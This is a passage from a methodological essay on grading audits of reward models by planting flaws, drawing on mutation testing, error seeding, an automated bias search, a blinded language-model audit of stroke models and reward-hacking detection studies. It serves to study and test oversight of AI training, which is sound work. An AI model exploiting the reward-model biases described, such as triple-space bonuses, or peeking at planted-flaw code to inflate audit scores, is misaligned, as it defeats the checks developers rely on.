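With 9.29% of the data deleted, two testers who followed the same procedure would disagree about half the time. Tambon et al. therefore propose reporting the probability of a kill instead of a yes or no.

The choice of statistic matters too. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues compared three definitions of a kill in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023). They used three learning algorithms on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For each algorithm and task, they trained 20 healthy agents and 20 agents with each mutation, such as noise added to the rewards.

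One definition, adapted from an earlier tool, paired each mutated agent with a healthy one and divided the mutated agent's average reward by the healthy agent's. A mutant counted as killed if this ratio was below 0.9 in at least 80% of the pairs. Another definition used DeepCrime's distribution test to compare the rewards of all the mutated agents with those of all the healthy ones. Of the 68 combinations of task, algorithm and mutation, the ratio test killed 44 and the distribution test killed 49. The distribution test killed six mutants that the ratio test missed, and missed one that the ratio test killed.

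Reward noise was one of those six, for the A2C algorithm on the pole task. Only 25% of the pairs had a ratio below 0.9, but the groups as a whole clearly differed. Comparing individual agents is unreliable because a healthy agent that happens to train badly can make its mutated partner look normal.

The remaining definition counted a mutant as caught if mutated agents differed from healthy ones by more than groups of healthy agents differed from one another. It caught eight of the 19 mutants that the distribution test had missed. Catching more mutants is an improvement only if the definition rarely flags healthy agents, so comparing definitions also requires their false alarm rates.

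A wrapper around the reward model keeps the planted flaw the same in every run, but an auditor may still find it in some runs and miss it in others, so the experimenter should report the share of runs that found it. Counting a flaw as found if any run reports it would be misleading, because an auditor with a 10% chance of finding it per run would find it at least once in 16 runs 81% of the time.

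An average over all flaws can also hide whether repeated runs would find more of them. Suppose one auditor always finds the same 10 of 20 flaws, and another has a 50% chance of finding each flaw on any run. Both average 50%. If a developer pools the reports from three runs, the first auditor still finds only half of the flaws, while the second finds 87.5% on average. Publishing the detection rate for each flaw would reveal this difference.

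### What to measure

The detection rate is the counterpart of the mutation score, but it is not enough on its own to judge an audit. The table gives the main measures for a hypothetical audit of 20 flawed copies and ten clean controls.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted flaws found / planted flaws that count | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Detection by strength | The same, for each strength | 10 of 10 at 2 points, 6 of 10 at 0.5 |
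| Detection by prevalence | The same, for each prevalence | 9 of 10 at 10% of answers, 7 of 10 at 1% |
| False reports on clean controls | False reports / clean copies audited | 10 reports on 10 copies (1 per copy) |
| Precision | True reports / all reports | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Rank | Place of the planted flaw in the auditor's list | Median of 2 |
| Cost | Total cost / planted flaws found | $320 / 16 = $20 |

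Reporting detection rates by flaw strength shows how weak a flaw can be before an audit starts to miss it. An auditor who finds every two-point bonus may still miss a bias as small as the Skywork model's 0.41 points for triple spaces.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured this with their planted bonus for openers, by adding random noise to the scores. In the first step of their search, the language model that suggests features could still suggest the opener when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But the model might also have suggested the opener without the bonus, which would make this result less impressive. Running the same step on scores without the bonus would show how often that happens. The estimates were also rough, because each setting had ten trials. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

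Clean controls matter because an auditor can raise its detection rate by reporting flaws more readily. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore gives detection rates at fixed false alarm rates. Its auditor had to distinguish language models fine-tuned for harmful purposes from harmlessly fine-tuned ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor's detection rates with three different sets of tools were similar, at 57.6%, 59.5% and 60.1%. At a 1% false alarm rate, they fell to 47.7%, 4.2% and 56.2%.

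Measuring such low rates takes many clean copies as controls. If an auditor raises no false alarms on ten clean copies, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%. With no false alarms on 100 clean copies, that upper limit drops to 3.7%.

Rank matters when developers read only the top of the list. A developer with time to check three reports would never reach a planted flaw in fortieth place, even though it counts as found. A fair comparison also gives both auditors the same budget, because a more expensive audit can try more ideas. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy spent the most on the language model that judged whether a feature was undesirable, and this expense led them to study only one family of reward models.

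### True reports of flaws that nobody planted

Precision and false reports are hard to define because the original reward model has flaws of its own. If an auditor of the "Certainly" copy reports that the model prefers triple spaces, the report matches nothing in the experimenter's notes but may be correct. Counting such reports as false would penalise the most thorough auditors.

Xi and colleagues faced the same problem with scientific papers, since a model might find a mistake that was already in the paper and get no credit for it. They reduced the risk by using only papers that had passed peer review at a major conference. Experimenters cannot do the same with reward models, because all the well-studied ones have known biases.

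They can, however, test each reported bias by measuring its strength in the model, as they did for the planted flaw before the audit, but on prompts the auditor has not used. Comparing the flawed copy with the original shows whether the bias came from the planting or was already there.

| Report | Effect in the flawed copy | Effect in the original | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "Certainly" as an opening | +1.7 | −0.3 | Planted flaw |
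| Favours triple spaces | +0.4 | +0.4 | Real flaw that nobody planted |
| Favours correct answers | +1.5 | +1.5 | Real preference, but not a flaw |
| Favours emoji | 0.0 | 0.0 | False report |

The precision of these four reports is 25% if only the planted flaw counts, 50% if the other real flaw counts too, and 75% if any correct description of the model counts. The experimenter has to choose one definition in advance. The second definition is the most useful to developers, but someone has to decide which preferences are flaws, and they can't do that from the scores alone.

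Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy gave this decision to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept a candidate bias only if the reward model preferred answers with the feature and Claude preferred answers without it, then removed any that people would not mind. When they tested the 17 remaining candidates on new prompts, ten were statistically significant for both models. The other seven may be false, or real but too weak to confirm with that number of prompts.

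Scorers must also choose how large an effect has to be to count. The clinical audit required at least 0.25 in the units of the model's output, and many of the reports that failed described real but smaller effects. Publishing the measured size of each effect along with the verdict lets readers apply their own threshold. Reports too vague to test, such as "scores are sometimes inconsistent", belong in a separate count, because leaving them out would let an auditor raise precision by being vague.

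### How much 20 flaws can show

An audit that finds 16 of 20 planted flaws scores 80%, but another 20 flaws of the same kinds might have given a different result. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the detection rate and n is the number of flaws. It works badly for small n. If the audit finds 19 of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, and if it finds all 20, the interval has zero width at 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty.

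Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for 95% confidence uses z = 1.96:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 flaws found out of 20, this gives about 58% to 92%. For 12 out of 20, it gives about 39% to 78%.

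The two intervals overlap widely, but intervals are a poor way to compare two audits because some flaws are harder to find than others. A better method is to give both auditors the same flaws and look only at those that one found and the other missed. If the auditors are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that found any given flaw in this group.

Suppose that, of 20 planted flaws, auditor A found 16 and auditor B found 12 of those 16 and no others. All four disagreements favour A. If the auditors were equally good, the probability that all four would favour the same auditor is 2 · (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so this is weak evidence that A is better. With 40 flaws and the same proportions, there would be eight disagreements and the probability would fall to 0.008. A standard test that ignored the fact that both auditors were tested on the same 40 flaws would give about 0.05.

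Repeated runs add less information than new flaws do. If an auditor found the "Certainly" bonus once, it will probably find it again. The clinical audit corrects for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs on each model, and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs on the same model. With 20 flaws and three runs each, n is 60. If ρ is 0, the runs count as 60 independent results, and if ρ is 0.5, they count as 30. If ρ is 1, they count as 20, because the extra runs always repeat the first result. Repeat runs also always gave the same result in the clinical audit, so its 72 runs on flawed models counted as 24.

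With ρ at 0.5, increasing the number of runs per flaw from three to ten more than triples the cost but raises the effective sample size only from 30 to 36. Spending the same money on 67 flaws with three runs each would raise it to about 100.

### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real flaws an audit missed. Software engineers call this method error seeding and usually credit it to Harlan Mills of IBM. Let S be the number of planted flaws, s the number of those that the audit found, and n the number of real flaws it found. If the audit finds the same share of both kinds, then n / N = s / S, where N is the total number of real flaws. This gives

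N = n · S / s

If an audit finds 16 of 20 planted flaws (s = 16, S = 20) and 8 real ones (n = 8), the estimated total is 10 real flaws, so about two remain unfound. The Wilson interval for the detection rate, 58% to 92%, corresponds to a total of about 9 to 14 real flaws.

That range covers only the uncertainty about the detection rate for planted flaws. It is valid only if real flaws are as likely to be found as planted ones. If they are half as likely to be found, the audit finds 40% of them, and the estimated total is 8 / 0.4, or 20. Twelve real flaws would then remain instead of two. The audit's results cannot be used to decide between these cases, because the audit would be expected to find 16 planted and eight real flaws in both.

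The estimate can also be wrong when some real flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a reward model has 10 real flaws that the audit finds 80% of the time and 10 that it can never find. The audit will find 8 flaws on average, and the formula will again give 10 when the true total is 20.

The comparison also requires equal effort on planted and real flaws. When the experimenter makes 20 copies of one reward model, each planted flaw appears in one copy, while the original's real flaws appear in all 20. An auditor with a 20% chance of noticing a particular real flaw in one copy has a 99% chance of noticing it at least once in 20. The experimenter should therefore take n from the audit of a single copy, preferably one with no planted flaw to distract the auditor.

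*Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind error seeding "troubling" but considers an estimate with known weaknesses better than a guess, and suggests making several estimates in different ways. For the audit above, an experimenter could at least show how the estimated total depends on how easy the real flaws are to find. The estimate is 10 real flaws if they are as easy to find as the planted ones, 20 if half as easy, and 40 if a quarter as easy.

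## Two experiments that graded auditors on planted flaws

Two studies from 2026 planted flaws in models and measured how often an auditor found them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted three flaws in a reward model, but only to test the first step of their automated search for biases. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang tested complete audits on 24 flawed models, but those models predict stroke outcomes.

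### How the automated search works

Wang and colleagues look for features that raise the reward model's score but make a second model, the judge, less likely to pick the answer. Let R(A) be the bias strength of a feature A, the average gain in score from adding it to an answer, and J(A) the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with A. A counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The team considered comparing answers that happen to have the feature with answers that don't, but this would take far too many samples for a rare feature.

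They therefore had language models rewrite existing answers and told them to leave even mistakes in place. Most of the original answers lacked the feature, so the unedited answer could serve as the other half of the pair. To check the pairs, the team showed some to a language model and asked it to name the feature that had changed. Its description essentially matched the true one in 238 of 255 cases.

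The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or dream interpretation. Six language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. The team then reverses the scores, so the answers that the reward model scored highest appear to be worst. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by reversed score, and suggests features that might explain the order. The reversal encourages this model to look for flaws in the answers that the reward model scored highest.

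The first step produces 64 candidate features, which then go through five rounds of selection:

1. From the second round on, a language model writes four variations on each surviving candidate.
2. The program measures R(A) for every candidate and drops up to 40% of them, starting with the lowest.
3. It measures J(A) for the rest and drops up to 30%, starting with those the judge likes most.
4. It keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A), or ten in the last round.

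The search tests 320 candidates per topic across five rounds. Wang and colleagues compared this version with one that used three rounds and eight variations, and with one that tested all 320 in a single round. Five rounds gave the best results and a single round the worst. The team ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases to compare, so the advantage of more rounds is uncertain.

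### What it found in the Skywork model

Ten of the search's 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B passed the retest on new prompts. To pass, a candidate needed significant results for both the reward model and the judge from at least two of the three rewriting models. The team tested this by doubling the median of the three p-values, multiplying it by 17 to correct for the number of candidates, and requiring a result below 0.01. The table shows two candidates that passed and two that didn't, with one value for each rewriting model.

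| Feature | Topic | Points added | Judge prefers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Confirmed |
| Advice to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy beliefs | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Confirmed |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Judge indifferent |
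| Long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok videos | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | Effect on score unconfirmed |

Three of the seven rejected candidates, including "Hope this helps!", had a clear effect on the score but failed because the judge didn't clearly dislike them. Long bullet points failed because the rewriting models gave inconsistent results. One produced an effect more than 20 times as large as another's, and only 77% of the rewritten answers had the feature.

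The triple-space bias also depends on the topic. Triple spaces clearly raised the score on 11 of the 20 topics, clearly lowered it on seven and made no clear difference on two. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy beliefs to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics is about 0.07 points, so an auditor who pooled the prompts would probably have missed the bias. A wrapper that adds the same bonus on every topic doesn't test whether auditors make this mistake.

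### A test of the first step

To find out whether the search might be missing important biases, Wang and colleagues planted three features that a program can detect by matching patterns in the text:

- an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly"
- section headings in Markdown
- bulleted or numbered lists

They used the same reward model to produce both the reward model's score and the judge's score. When an answer had the planted feature, they added b to the first score and subtracted b from the second, so the two always disagreed about the feature. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. A trial succeeded if the language model suggested the planted feature after reading the sorted answers.

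In the first experiment, which varied the noise, the language model could still suggest the opening when the noise was far larger than the bonus. If the noise has a standard deviation ten times the bonus, an answer with the opening outscores an otherwise equal answer only 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that the language model also suggests features that don't separate high scores from low ones, so guesswork may explain some of its successes.

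The second experiment varied how common the features were by changing the topic, and auditors succeeded most often when the features were moderately common. If the language model reads eight answers to a prompt, it will almost always see answers with and without the feature when half of all answers have it, but only 15% of the time when 2% do. Both experiments ran ten trials per condition, so they show only broad trends.

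Neither experiment ran the five rounds of selection, so the success rates do not apply to the whole search. The later rounds could do better than the first step, which can only suggest features that appear in the samples. Seven of the ten confirmed biases appeared in 6% or fewer of the sampled answers. Triple spaces appeared in 0.0%, so they presumably came from a later variation on some other candidate.

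The later rounds could also lose a flaw that the first step found. A real judge might not penalise an answer for opening with "Certainly", and the search would then discard the planted bonus, just as the final test rejected "Hope this helps!". The experiment ruled this out by building a penalty for the feature into the judge's role.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That goes further than the test supports, because all three planted features were familiar and the test covered only one step of the search. A complete test would add a bonus for some feature to the reward model, run the whole search with the real judge, and check whether that feature is among the final candidates.

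### A blinded audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang ran complete audits and included clean controls. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Each model receives 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient is drowsy, and predicts one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. They trained four kinds of model for each outcome, eight clean models in all, and made three flawed copies of each.

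The models express risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. Each flaw was a term added to the log-odds, as in a wrapper around a reward model. There were three kinds:

- **A group with underestimated risk.** The flaw subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A risk of 20% becomes 8%.
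- **A reversed effect.** If drowsiness adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds, the flaw subtracts 1.6, so drowsiness now seems to protect the patient.
- **A sudden step.** The flaw adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary cut point, such as an age of 69.

The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It could write short programs that sent invented patients to the audited model and received its predictions, but it had no access to that model's weights or files. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions, and a typical audit took 16 minutes and used 12 programs. Its instructions were to explain the model and list its problems, with no mention of a planted flaw.

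The team amended seven points of its plan before the first audit, partly because error messages from the query tool exposed the code that added the flaw. After fixing this, the team logged all 1,219 programs the auditor ran in these audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model. The plan was in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have weaker evidence that the team set the judging rules in advance.

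The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%, calculated using a sample size of 24 rather than 72. The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

All three misses involved the reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder, which makes it hard to judge where things are. This was the weakest of the eight reversals, changing affected patients' log-odds by 0.58 on average. The auditor always found the reversed effect of an irregular heartbeat, which changed the log-odds by 0.63. Every other flaw changed them by at least 1. Two flaws below that size are too few to show how small a flaw the auditor can detect.

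### The other problems on the auditor's lists

The auditor reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them by querying the models, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. The team had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or underestimated group had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
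| Real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Real only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang divided the failed reports into these groups after seeing the results, so the boundaries are less trustworthy than the original rule. Still, only about one report in seven described something that the program couldn't find at all.

Reports of reversed effects were much less reliable than the overall figures suggest. A program could check 113 of these reports, and only 22 passed. At least 21 of those 22 described the planted flaws. Of the 91 that failed, 29 were true of at least 5% of patients, and the program found no trace of the other 62.

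The auditor made more reports on clean models than on flawed ones, averaging 17.3 per run compared with 10.0. Perhaps a serious flaw distracted it from trivial ones. It made only 1.5 reports per run on logistic regressions, which are fairly smooth, but 19.0 and 22.5 on two kinds of model whose predictions naturally move in small steps. Most of the reports on those two were about the steps. A rate of false reports measured on one kind of model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

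Reading only the first item on each list wouldn't solve the problem. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first item passed the check in six of those runs, and the program found no trace of it in 11. So a developer who didn't know which models were flawed would get a warning about nearly every model, and would have to check each warning on the model.

### The script that found every flaw

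Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that audited the same models by querying them. It searched for groups of patients with unexpected predictions, checked a list of ten risk factors for effects in the wrong direction, and looked for the largest step in each continuous input. It found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check.

The comparison gave the script an advantage. Its designers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it the list of risk factors, while the language model had to rely on its own medical knowledge. The script also measured effects the same way the check did, so its reports were almost certain to pass. An early version of the script had found none of the planted groups in a trial on simulated data, and the team improved it before the audits began.

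However, the language model also had help, because its prompt named the same three kinds of problem and gave a format for reporting each one. The 96% detection rate therefore applies to an auditor that knows what kinds of flaw to look for. A reward-model audit would be similarly easy if the prompt said "look for bonuses for particular opening words". Liu and Yang acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told what to look for, which is where a language model should have its main advantage over a script.

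### From 25 inputs to open text

Much of the experimental procedure would work for reward models with little change. An experimenter can fix the rules in advance, mix flawed copies with clean ones, log every query and have a program check every report. The automated search by Wang and colleagues already includes such a check, because it measures how each suggested feature affects the reward model's scores.

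The detection rate is much less likely to carry over. A stroke model has 25 inputs, which form 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, so a program can work through the combinations, but nobody can list all the features an answer might have. The auditor of a stroke model can also change a patient's age and keep the other 24 inputs the same. Changing one feature of an answer usually means rewriting it, and the three estimates for long bullet points (6.37, 0.27 and 0.99) show how much the result can depend on who does the rewriting.

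The list of inputs also makes rare flaws easier to find. One planted reversal concerned unconscious patients and affected only 1% of predictions, but the auditor found it in all three runs. It could see that unconsciousness was an input and make up as many unconscious patients as it needed. The first step of the reward-model search relies on sampled answers, so it has trouble finding features that rarely appear in them. An auditor that wrote its own test answers would depend less on how common a feature was, but would still have to think of the feature.

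Medicine also has a standard of correctness that reward-model scores lack. Doctors know unconsciousness after a stroke is a bad sign, so a model that treats it as a good sign is flawed.

The clinical flaws were also large. In a reward model that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, adding one point to an answer raises its log-odds of winning by one, so most of the clinical flaws correspond to bonuses of a point or more. The triple-space bias reaches that size on political questions but is 0.59 points on requests for help with unethical behaviour. How noticeable a bonus is also depends on how widely the scores vary, but the clinical experiment provides the least evidence about flaws of around half a point.

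Liu and Yang separately tested whether surprising patterns in the models were true of real patients. The auditor described the models accurately, with formulas that accounted for 97.6% of the variation in their predictions. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs with random directions. An auditor of reward models could likewise describe a preference correctly but be wrong about whether people share it, so whether people share it needs to be tested separately.

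### No comparison of whole reward-model audits yet

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have planted flaws in reward models and compared complete audits by how many of the flaws they found. New auditing methods have relied on other evidence. For example, He et al. used RewardExplainer to derive six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model. They then used findings like these to retrain three reward models, and all three improved on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking. This suggests that at least some of the suspected biases were real, but not how many biases the method missed.

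The experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues comes closest to a comparison, but it ranked eight detectors by how accurately they dated the start of the hacking in training logs. In the instruction-following run that rewarded particular words, Claude Code with the Haiku model (34 steps off) ranked above Claude Code with a Qwen model (104 steps off). Yet only the Qwen version identified the policy's overuse of "empower", while the Haiku version attributed the hacking to growing length.

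*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies mutation testing to a language model that audits financial agents. The paper uses matched cases with zero, one or two defects, and the auditor's detection rate differed between cases with one defect and cases with more. This matters for reward models because they rarely have just one flaw. Liu and Yang planted a single flaw in each model, but the Skywork model has at least ten confirmed biases even without a planted flaw.

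## Whether finding planted flaws predicts finding real ones

A high detection rate on planted flaws is useful to a developer only if the auditor would also find flaws that nobody planted. Mutation testers make a similar assumption about artificial and real faults in software, and researchers have checked it against nearly 2,000 real bugs. Their results are fairly encouraging for software, but some of the reasoning doesn't apply to reward models.

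### The assumptions behind mutation testing

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced in 1978. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs. The coupling hypothesis is that tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.

Offutt later split the coupling hypothesis into two claims, as *Mutation Testing Theory* explains. The first is that tests that kill all mutants with a single change also kill a large percentage of mutants with several changes. The second is about faults in general, including those that programmers make. Researchers can check the first claim without any real bugs, because a tool can produce both kinds of mutant. But a mutation score is informative about real bugs only if the second claim also holds. Similarly, an auditor might reliably find combinations of planted bonuses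 and still miss the biases that ordinary training produces.

The competent programmer hypothesis is controversial even for software. *Mutation testing*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, cites a study in which about 60% of 290 fixes to the program AspectJ changed more than one line, while a typical mutant changes only one. In a larger study, only 10% of fixes changed a single line. But *The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, cites evidence that about 90% of faults involve fewer than ten tokens, the words and symbols that make up a program. Both findings can be true, since a fix may change two or three tokens on each of several lines.

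### Combining simple faults

The evidence for the claim about mutants is strong. In experiments by Lipton and by Offutt, which Gopinath and colleagues summarise, tests written for mutants with one change also killed up to 99% of mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample with three.

The claim can fail when one fault masks another. If one fault adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5, the total is correct and the test passes. Gopinath and colleagues calculated how often this should happen. Suppose a program passes the result of a function g to a function h, and a test exposes a fault in g because h receives a wrong value and the final output is wrong. If h is also faulty, it masks the fault in g only if it happens to turn that wrong value into the correct output.

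If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are n^m functions that could take its place. Fixing the output for one particular input leaves n^(m−1) of them. If all are equally likely, then

probability of masking = n^(m−1) / n^m = 1/n

A function that returns yes or no would mask the first fault half the time, and one that returns a whole number from 0 to 999 would mask it once in 1,000 cases.

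The functions are not equally likely in practice, because a faulty function usually resembles the correct one. Gopinath and colleagues argue that masking is still unlikely, because the correct h turned the wrong value into a visibly wrong output and a function that resembles h will probably do the same. They also tested the prediction on 25 open-source Java libraries. They reversed past changes to each library one at a time, kept the reversals that made a test fail, and combined random pairs of these to make 1,126 programs. They estimate that more than 99% of the tests that detected the separate faults also detected the combination.

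The calculation covers only faults that act in separate steps. Suppose a function should swap two values, turning (x, y) into (y, x). One fault makes it return (x, x) and another makes it return (y, y). Together they make it return (x, y). Gopinath and colleagues treat such a combination as a new fault, and tests for the two original faults may not catch it.

### Mutants and real bugs

In 2014, Just, Jalali and colleagues published the largest early test of the claim about real faults, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and made 230,000 mutants of the fixed code. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without the one that exposed the bug. They counted the bug as coupled to a mutant if that test also detected the mutant and the other tests had missed it.

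By this measure, 262 of the 357 bugs (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. Part of the effect came from tests that ran more of the program than before, which tends to kill more mutants regardless of the bug. Among tests that ran no new code, 59% killed an additional mutant, and the average number of additional mutants killed was two.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar share at Google. They had records of almost 15 million mutants, which they used mainly to study how developers responded to them. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the less often new mutants in that file survived (rank correlation −0.50). To study real bugs, the team took 1,502 that developers had marked high priority and generated nearly 400,000 mutants around the fixes. For 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, the tests that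 existed before the fix missed at least one mutant that the tests added with the fix caught. Seeing that mutant earlier might have prompted someone to write the missing test.

Just and colleagues examined all 95 of their bugs that were not coupled to any mutant, and Petrović and colleagues examined a random 50 of their 459 such bugs.

| Why no mutant matched the bug | Just and colleagues | Petrović and colleagues |
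|---|---|---|
| An existing operator was too limited | 25 (26%) | 14 (28%) |
| A suitable operator was missing | 7 (7%) | 13 (26%) |
| No obvious operator could produce such a mutant | 63 (66%) | 23 (46%) |

Better operators would help with the first two rows. For instance, one Java bug came from searching for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and an operator could easily swap the two search commands. In the bottom row, 37 of the 63 bugs that Just and colleagues found were wrong or oversimplified algorithms that developers had to rework. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one. A reward model can have a similar problem if it accurately predicts which answer a reader will like at first sight, but its developers wanted it to predict which answer would help most.

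Even when a bug has a matching mutant, most mutants around it may be uninformative. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, applied a stricter definition to 144 Java bugs, calling a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the bug did, for the same reasons. About half of the bugs had at least one such mutant, but only 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants qualified, even though all were on lines that the bug fixes changed. Some mutation operators produced strongly coupled mutants much more often than others, and dropping the weakly coupled operators would have removed 81% of the mutants.

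All these studies used bugs that developers had already found, so they can't show whether mutants resemble the bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Larger sets of tests find more of everything

A set of tests with a high mutation score may find more bugs only because it contains more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested this on 299 bugs in Java and C programs in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* For each bug, they drew thousands of random sets of tests from a large pool and checked whether sets with higher mutation scores were more likely to expose the bug. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sets varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the sets were the same size.

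Still, for 197 of the bugs, the top-scoring 10% of test sets exposed the bug significantly more often than random sets of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bug, so the rest added noise to the score. Differences between middling scores may therefore mean little, even if the top-scoring sets expose real bugs more often.

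Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to comparing random test sets of equal size. They argue that size is not a confounder to be held fixed, and that holding it fixed creates unrealistic test sets. A developer who writes tests until they detect every mutant (a copy of the program with a planted fault) will end up with more tests than one who stops when every line has run, and the extra tests are part of what the method achieves.

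An audit with ten times the budget will probably find more planted flaws and more real ones. Whether to control for budget depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished audit doesn't need to, because a thorough audit is more trustworthy whatever made it thorough. But controlling for budget is necessary when choosing between two methods that cost the same, and planted flaws could be a much weaker guide to that choice.

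### A reward model has no nearly correct version

The competent programmer hypothesis has no obvious counterpart for reward models, because people don't write reward models by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the scores fit the comparisons, and nobody knows what weights a correct model would have or even, for some questions, what scores it would give.

A flaw can be diffuse, like the value biases that Christian and colleagues studied. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Using word lists from psychology, they compared the scores of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "love". Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked achievement words higher than models built on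 Google's Gemma did, and relationship words lower. The difference was of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and appeared across 54 versions of the question.

The bias comes from the language models that developers build reward models from. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in the words they were likely to produce before anyone had trained them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both, using the same comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but remained after that. In other runs, offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their unusual training method may have preserved it.

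No small edit would correct either kind of model, because the preference is spread over hundreds of words and "love" is no more correct than "freedom" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. An auditor who tested one word might see a small effect and dismiss it as noise, so a planted bonus for the single word "Certainly" is a poor substitute for such a bias.

However, many documented flaws in reward models are simple and local, such as the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" and the Skywork model's bonus for triple spaces on some topics. For these flaws, a nearly correct version of the model does exist in a useful sense, because subtracting the bonus or penalty would repair the scores. Fein and colleagues reduced several biases by removing a single direction from the activations, which also suggests that some flaws resemble small edits to a model.

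Most known flaws in reward models are simple, but this is weak evidence that most flaws are. Researchers found most of the known ones with methods that test features someone can name in a few words, and such methods are more likely to find simple flaws.

Experimenters can also plant broader flaws. Christian and colleagues did this on a small scale to find a way to compare the values of two language models. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words connected with authority, then checked which of several measures best recovered those words. To test an audit, an experimenter could fine-tune a language model on text that praises ambition, build a reward model from that model, and use the word lists to confirm that the scores have shifted. A good audit report would have to describe the general preference, since no single word would account for it.

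### Why coupling may be weaker in audits

Tests written for simple mutants often catch complex faults because they check the program's output, so they fail when that output is wrong, whatever the cause. By contrast, an audit that adds "Certainly" to answers and measures the change in score can detect a preference for that word and almost nothing else.

The script that audited the stroke models is an extreme case because it got a perfect score but would have missed any flaw that didn't resemble one of the three kinds its designers had in mind. An auditor who reads high-scoring answers and follows up whatever looks odd can find flaws that nobody listed in advance. The same detection rate on planted flaws may therefore better predict success on real ones for an open-ended search than for a checklist.

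### Flaws that hide each other

Flaws can also mask each other more easily in an audit than in the calculation by Gopinath and colleagues. A reward model's score can take so many values that two flaws will rarely cancel exactly on a single answer. But an auditor who records only which of two answers scores higher reduces the output to two values, and one who compares averages may lose even more information.

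Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to long answers and subtracts 1.25 points from answers with lists. The auditor has 100 long answers, 90 of them with lists, and 100 short answers, 10 of them with lists. All 200 answers are equally good.

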